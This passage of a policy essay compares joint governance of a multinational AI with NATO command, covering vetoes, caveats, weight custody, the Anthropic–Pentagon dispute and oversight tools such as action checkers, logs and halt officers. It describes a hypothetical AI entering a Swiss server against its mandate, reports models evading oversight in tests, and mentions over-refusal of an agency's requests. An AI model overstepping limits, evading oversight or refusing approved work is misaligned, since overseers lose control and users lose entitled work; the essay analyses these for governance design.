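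Hackers have broken into hospitals in several of these countries. The director asks the members for the 90-day transfer set out above. France opposes it from the start. The Netherlands is willing, but worries that spies could exploit the flaws the AI finds in hospital software. It enters a caveat that the project must report every flaw to the software's maker, and that no member's intelligence service may keep one for itself.

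Three weeks after the work begins, the AI follows an intruder out of a Canadian hospital's network and into a server in Switzerland, which clause 3 forbids. The director reports the breach, and France demands a recall.

The outcome depends on who has ultimate authority:

| | Germany has it alone | The members have it together and vote | Each member has its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the director start? | Yes, if Germany agrees | Yes, with two-thirds of the votes and four of the five members | Yes, on any copy that a member lends |
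| Does the Dutch caveat apply? | To the whole system, only if Germany accepts it | To the whole system, if the members adopt it | To the Dutch copy |
| Does France's demand end the work? | Only if Germany agrees | It stops the work for up to 72 hours, and ends it if one more member changes sides | Only on a copy that France has lent |
| Who can stop the AI everywhere? | Germany | The members together | Nobody |

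### Germany decides alone

If Germany is the sole holder, the director only has to call Berlin. Germany can accept the Dutch caveat out of courtesy or because it wants Dutch help, and it can end the work within minutes if what happened in Switzerland alarms it. If Germany is not alarmed, France can only protest.

The other four would still have some influence through what they supply. The Netherlands could close its data centre to the work, and France could call its engineers home, as Germany withdrew its AWACS crews in 2011. Either step would slow the project but not stop it while the weights and most of the chips were in Germany. Germany could also promise in a treaty to respect caveats and to suspend work at any member's request. Those promises would give close allies some assurance, but the other members could not enforce them by switching the system off.

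Countries that paid two-thirds of the cost might still accept this for the same reason Forethought offers for giving the United States a majority. A country that could build the AI alone has little reason to join on worse terms, and its partners may prefer a small say to none. The argument is much weaker for Germany in this example, since it could not have built the system by itself.

### The members vote

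Under collective authority, the members would first have to agree on what kind of decision this is. If cyber defence is an ordinary task that needs a simple majority, Germany and Canada can approve it on their own with their combined 54 per cent, and the Dutch caveat fails.

If it is a major decision under Forethought's rule, the supporters need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the members, which means four of the five. Germany, Canada and Norway have only 60 per cent of the votes and are only three countries. France has refused, so they need the Netherlands and must accept its caveat to get its support. The four then have 72 per cent, and the Netherlands, with 12 per cent of the votes, has produced a rule that binds the whole system.

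The outcome of France's demand for recall depends on the default. Under clause 7, the work stops at once and the supporters must win again within 72 hours. If all four still support the transfer, they have 72 per cent and the AI resumes work. If Norway has withdrawn its support over the Swiss incident, the remaining three countries have 66 per cent, so they fail both tests and the transfer ends.

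If the instrument had instead treated recall as a major decision, recall would have needed two-thirds of the vote. France and Norway would have had 34 per cent, about half of that. Even with the Netherlands they would have had 46 per cent, and Germany and Canada could have kept the AI at work against the wishes of the other three members. The voting shares are the same in both cases, but here the two-thirds requirement falls on the members who want recall. The recall clause may therefore matter more than the voting shares, even if members negotiate hard over the shares and leave the clause to the lawyers.

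Intelsat's falling threshold would help with a member that holds out only to win concessions. But its 60-day wait is useless here, because it would use up most of a 90-day transfer while the hackers carried on.

The result would change again if every member had a kill switch that it could use alone, because France could then ignore the vote and turn the data centres off. Forethought wants the switches for a case in which one country seizes the system, but a switch would work just as well in an argument about Switzerland. The members would need a written rule on when anyone may use a switch, and they would have to trust one another to follow it.

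### Each member takes a copy

The members could also train the model together and then each take a copy of the weights home. This design is the closest of the three to NATO in form, because each government keeps full command of its own system and lends it to the director on its own terms. Germany, Canada and Norway might lend theirs without conditions, and the Netherlands with its caveat. France would lend nothing, or would end its loan after the incident. The director would have to track which rules applied to each copy, as NATO commanders in Afghanistan did with their contingents.

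But the caveat would protect much less than the Dutch want. The Dutch copy would report the flaws it found to the software companies, but the Canadian copy might find the same flaws and pass them to Canadian intelligence. France could withdraw its copy, but that would not end the work it objected to. The director would lose some computing power but no abilities, since the other copies can do everything the French one could. Germany could even retrain its copy to attack foreign networks without asking anyone.

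Giving every member the same copy would not make them equal, either. Norway might lack the chips to run its copy on a large scale. It could rent time in the German data centre, but Germany could refuse.

A Taipei Times (2025) article on cooperation between middle powers outlined an "Airbus for AI" that would go further still. A joint laboratory would train a family of base models (general models that others can adapt) and make them freely available. Every member could then use the AI for cyber defence without permission, but hackers could also use it.

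## Would the division hold for an AI as it does for troops?

NATO's division of authority relies on five obvious facts about soldiers. A Dutch brigade, for example, is a separate unit, and it can go home. Its officers can refuse an order, and they often have time to consult the Dutch government first. The government can also find out what orders the brigade has received. A jointly built AI may lack all five of these properties, so NATO's model is useful only as far as the partners can find substitutes for them.

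### No national part to withdraw

The Dutch brigade belongs to the Netherlands both before and after the transfer. But when five countries train a model together, their data and chips all go into producing one set of weights, so no part of the weights is Dutch or Norwegian. If the Netherlands left the project, the only sure way to remove its data from the model would be to retrain it without that data.

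The partners cannot divide an AI as they can a brigade, which is a good objection to that comparison, but they cannot divide an AWACS aircraft either. A partner that disliked a task could still withdraw its engineers, its data centre or its future payments, as Germany withdrew its AWACS crews in 2011.

But withdrawing people would affect an AI less than an AWACS aircraft, which needs a full crew for every flight. A trained model needs staff to keep its data centre running, but one country's engineers can do that for everybody. Closing a data centre would have more effect. If a fifth of the project's chips were in the Netherlands, the Dutch government could take away a fifth of the computing power, though the AI could still do the task on the other chips.

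A member that wants to be sure the AI won't do a task therefore needs a veto over the whole system. Vetoes that are easy to promise at the start of a project become harder to honor as it grows.

### The arithmetic of vetoes

Suppose each of N members independently allows a given task with probability p. If the system needs every member's permission, the probability that it can do the task is p^N. With 32 members, as in NATO, each allowing 95 per cent of tasks, this is 0.95^32, or about 0.19, so together they would block about four tasks out of five.

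In a force made up of national contingents, by contrast, the commander needs only one willing member, so a task fails only if all of them refuse. If each of N members agrees independently with probability p, the probability that at least one will do it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. General Short relied on this in Kosovo when one country rejected a target and he assigned it to another country's aircraft.

| Members | Everyone must allow the task; each allows 95% | Everyone must allow the task; each allows 99% | One willing member is enough; each allows only 50% |
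|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 97% |
| 12 | 54% | 89% | 99.98% |
| 32 | 19% | 72% | over 99.99% |

For a system with 32 vetoes to do nine tasks out of ten, each member could object to only about one task in 300.

Assuming independence usually makes vetoes look worse than they are, because allies tend to object to the same things. If all 32 members always agreed, the system could do 95 per cent of tasks, the same as a system with one owner. Real alliances are somewhere in between. Suppose 90 per cent of tasks are routine and every member allows them, while the other 10 per cent are contentious and each member independently allows half of those. Each member still allows 95 per cent of tasks on average, but the system can now do about 90 per cent of all tasks instead of 19 per cent, though almost none of the contentious ones. This could be acceptable for a project that mainly plans hospital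 staffing, but probably not for one meant for defence.

The divisible force also looks less impressive when its members agree, because if they all refuse together, the commander has no willing member to turn to. A member must be able as well as willing to do the work, and many allies lacked the means to bomb Libya. If only one country has what a task needs, the other 31 don't make the task any more likely to get done.

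Members' objections could also overlap less than they would if they were independent. If twenty members each objected to a different 5 per cent of tasks, together they would block every task.

The formula also treats p as fixed, but governments can change their minds, as France did over the Yugoslav power lines. The value of p also depends on whether a government can stay out of an operation, an option that made the Libyan one easier to approve. A government that cannot keep its own share of an AI out of a task has more reason to veto the task, so p would probably be lower for a joint AI than for an alliance of separate armies.

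Voting reduces the problem a good deal. With five members who each allow 95 per cent of tasks, requiring only four to agree would raise the share of usable tasks from 77 to 98 per cent. The figure is 94 per cent in the example of the German, French, Canadian, Dutch and Norwegian project, where a major decision also needs two-thirds of the votes and Germany, with 34 per cent, can block a task by itself. But voting works by letting the majority use a member's data centre, money and reputation for work that the member opposed.

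### Weights that do not come home

When Spain withdrew its soldiers from Kosovo, their abilities left with them. But a member of a joint AI project that tells another to return a copy of the weights cannot be sure that no second copy exists.

When the American company Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude to the US military, it was like a government lending a brigade that it could not order home. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used a version for national security work, supplied through other companies' platforms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, records as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down this model once it is in place. Anthropic's terms barred some uses, but it had no technical means of enforcing them.

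Nobody can take back the AI's finished work either. If the AI finds a flaw in hospital software and a Canadian official reads about it, nobody can make the official forget. The same is true of troops, since a government that withdraws them cannot take back what its scouts have told a NATO general.

The partners can avoid most of the difficulty by keeping the weights in the project's own data centres and lending only the use of them, as countries do with their satellites. An AI is easier to recall than troops while its weights stay there, but practically impossible to recall once the weights leave. The partners would have to spend heavily on security, because they could not recall a stolen copy either.

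### What the Pentagon feared from its supplier

A supplier that cannot switch a model off may still influence the next model. American courts considered this in 2026, in a dispute over restrictions that closely resemble caveats.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on the department's use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not foreseen what AI could do in surveillance. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026. Anthropic refused the day before, and within a week he had formally designated it a supply chain risk. He relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

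NATO commanders who had dealt with caveats would have recognized the Pentagon's complaints. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company wanted an "operational veto". He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their bans. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that it had never objected to a particular military operation, so on his account the company had written caveats but never used a red card.

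On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic under one of the laws. She held that the law was aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and she noted that the government's reasons had changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might well alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions of the model.

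On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the government did not have to show a bad motive, since the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had pointed out that it had no remote kill switch, but the judges replied that the company shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions.

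Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

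The two courts disagreed much more about the law than about the technology. By the end, the argument in both was about Anthropic's power to train the next model. In a joint project, the power to retrain is part of the ultimate authority that members would keep. A member that relied on the AI for its defence might see its partners' ultimate authority as a danger, even if they had never misused it. NATO commanders complain about caveats, but they seldom have to worry that a member's training will give its troops a hidden loyalty.

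Testing is the obvious safeguard against a hidden bias. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version of Claude before anyone used it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would miss such a bias. A joint project could go further by having each member test a new version and keeping the old one in service until enough members were satisfied. This would slow every improvement, and a well-hidden flaw might still get through.

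Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The objection is reasonable when someone has to request an exception by telephone during an operation. It is weaker against two bans that were in the contract from the start, because a commander can plan around them.

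A contract between a company and its own government is only a rough guide to what allies would do. The Pentagon could also buy from another company. In May, Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that the government could just not buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A country that had spent years and billions on a joint AI could not leave so easily. But the largest member might well have its own AI, and then it would have little reason to accept anyone's caveats.

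### An AI has no government to telephone

A Dutch brigadier who receives an order nobody foresaw can call The Hague. An AI can refuse such an order only if its training leads it to, and the people who trained it may not have thought of the case.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises how the revision of 29 October 2026 ranks the people who give instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers, who build applications on a model, direct it within those boundaries, and users direct its work subject to both. Under company policy, benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one for a model to pursue autonomously. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow the chain of command even when some people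 might disagree with the result in a particular case.

OpenAI's revised Model Spec leaves more to a model's judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, but *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that the model should remain faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI also added a principle that models should cooperate with people who monitor, correct or stop them, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

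This resembles delegation within NATO. In a joint project, the member governments would take OpenAI's place, the director would take the developer's, and the analysts who type the requests would be the users. But OpenAI is a single company, and the ranking has only one place at the top, so the governments would have to agree on a common position before anyone trains it into the model. The ranking has no level at which the Netherlands alone could refuse.

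The project could put a Dutch caveat into the AI in two ways. Engineers could train the model to follow it, which would make it hard to get around but also slow to change, even for the Dutch. Or the director could write it into the AI's standing instructions, where a Dutch minister could have it amended the same day. But the director could also delete it, so the Dutch would want a lock on that part of the instructions.

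Neither method is fully reliable yet. OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not fully comply with the revised rules, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). According to Lin's ruling, models such as Claude can depart from their trainers' goals, and the risk grows when they work with little supervision. In tests, some models have also evaded human oversight.

Models also sometimes refuse too much. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. When Anthropic found out, it worked with the agency to fix the problem. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals judges in Washington, who worried about a more dangerous form of this failure, with "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing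 military operations to fail.

Better rules would help only up to a point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. In such cases, a soldier would ask national authorities at home for instructions.

Soldiers are not perfectly reliable either, and nobody could have rehearsed Jackson's argument with Clark about Pristina airport. But before the members of a joint project rely on an AI, they can give it the same forbidden request in a thousand wordings and count how often it complies. They can also count how often it refuses work they have approved.

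Trained refusals therefore suit clear bans, such as the ban on entering a computer without its owner's consent. For unclear cases, the members could train the AI to stop and ask a person. Officials would then keep the power of national refusal, and the AI would only have to stop when an authorised official orders it to and recognise when to ask. Even that demands a lot of present models, but much less than working out what the Dutch cabinet would think.

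### Seconds and hours

During the Kosovo war, General Short complained about waiting while allies called their capitals. The same delay is much more serious with an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. An agent that takes one action a second takes 3,600 during an hour's meeting, and a thousand copies take 3.6 million, so the AI may have finished a task by the time ministers object to it.

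Governments do not need to approve every action, though. A joint project could approve types of task in advance, as NATO's members do for air policing, and require a separate decision only at a few risky steps. For example, the AI might need approval before entering a new network or installing a repair on a computer that controls hospital ventilators.

A pause is also less risky for an AI than for troops. An AI can stop halfway through a search for software flaws and carry on the next day, while a brigade is in danger if it stops halfway across a river. The exception is work against an opponent who is still active. If the AI is following an intruder through a hospital's network, an hour's wait may give the intruder time to lock the patients' records.

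The members could therefore set a different default for each class of task. Routine repairs on their own networks could go ahead unless someone objected, while any action affecting a foreign network would wait for consent. Choosing the defaults would be politically contentious, because a government that expects to object will want the AI to wait, while one under attack will want it to act without delay.

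Software can do some of the checking. A separate program could compare each proposed action with the written limits and block those that break them, much faster than an official could. If the members did not trust one another's programs, each could run its own. But adding vetoes would still stop more harmless tasks. If five checkers each wrongly stopped 1 per cent of harmless tasks, and their mistakes were independent, they would stop almost 5 per cent between them. Checkers built on the same model would make many of the same mistakes, so together they would stop fewer harmless tasks but also miss many of the same harmful ones.

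### Who sees the tasks?

A member cannot object to a task that it doesn't know about. Anthropic was in this position with the Pentagon because it could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude. The military version of Claude gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores. Its contract included two firm bans, but the company could not check whether anyone was following them.

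Even asking how Claude had been used was awkward. Media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a Pentagon contractor, about how its technology had contributed to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt whether Claude would keep working. A joint project's founding agreement would need to give every member an explicit right to ask how the AI is used, so that the others do not read a question as a threat.

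Instructions to an AI could be recorded more completely than orders to an army. A general may give an unrecorded order by radio or in conversation, but every instruction to an AI in the project's own data centres passes through computers that can store it. The director could therefore give members the complete list that the draft transfer instrument requires, showing who asked for what and which networks the AI touched.

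Some members will not want a complete list to exist. In 1999 the United States kept its stealth aircraft out of the orders that its allies saw, and an intelligence service would be very unlikely to let four foreign governments read its questions to a shared AI. As a compromise, all members could see the class of each task, the country that requested it and the networks involved, while a few inspectors with security clearance read the contents. Most members would then have to trust the inspectors. If they could not agree on this, members would move their most sensitive work to national systems and give the joint AI only what they did not mind sharing.

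The volume of records is a separate difficulty. An officer reading one entry a second, day and night, would need more than eleven days to read a million entries, and a large system could produce that many in a morning. The members would have to check a sample or use another AI to search the records. Neither method would show for certain why the AI had acted as it did. The Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

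### What each remedy costs

If each member has a separate copy, no member can veto another's work, but nobody can stop the AI everywhere. Separate copies also make theft more likely. If each data centre had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing the weights to thieves in a given year, the chance of at least one theft across five centres would be almost 10 per cent, and one theft would be enough to give the thieves the model. Separate copies make sense for models that the members would accept anyone having, but the members have the least reason to govern those models jointly.

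Quotas, like those for the C-17s at Pápa, are much cheaper, and they let a small member do its routine work without being outvoted. Because quotas don't limit what a member does with its hours, the members would still need a common list of forbidden tasks and someone to check that everybody kept to it. They would also need a rule for taking hours away, in an emergency, from a member that had paid for them.

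Requiring several keys, as Forethought proposes, would protect the weights from a single member. If a five-member project required four keys, any two members could keep the other three out, whether on principle, to win a concession or because they had lost their keys. The delay could be a serious problem if the project needed to restart its AI during a crisis. Keys also have no effect on daily tasks once the system is running, so they guard against seizure and copying but not against a director who gives the AI the wrong work. The project could require fresh keys every 90 days, but a member might then threaten to withhold its key over an unrelated dispute.

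Narrow mandates make vetoes less of a problem, because members can approve routine work separately from the tenth that is contentious. The main drawbacks are the time and bargaining they require. Ten classes of task with 90-day mandates would need about forty renewals a year, and a member could ask for a favour at each one. A mandate might also run out in the middle of an attack. An automatic extension of a few days would prevent that, but someone would have to decide what counted as an attack, and a director who wanted more time would have a reason to call something an attack.

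National officers with the power to halt a task are the closest equivalent to NATO's red card. They can judge cases that nobody foresaw, and they can act before their governments reach the right minister. Staffing one post around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, so five members with one post each would need at least 21 officers. Each officer would have to understand the system well enough to distinguish dangerous tasks from merely unusual ones. Because the officers would be able to prevent harm, their presence could also add to their governments' legal liability.

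The officers would stop some harmless work by mistake, so the length of a halt matters. If an officer could stop a task once, for two hours, and only a government could extend that, a false alarm would usually do little harm. But the Pentagon called Anthropic's two written bans and a telephone call an operational veto, and a foreign officer with a stop button would have far more power over an operation than that. A member with its own AI would probably use it for military operations and leave the officers to oversee everything else.
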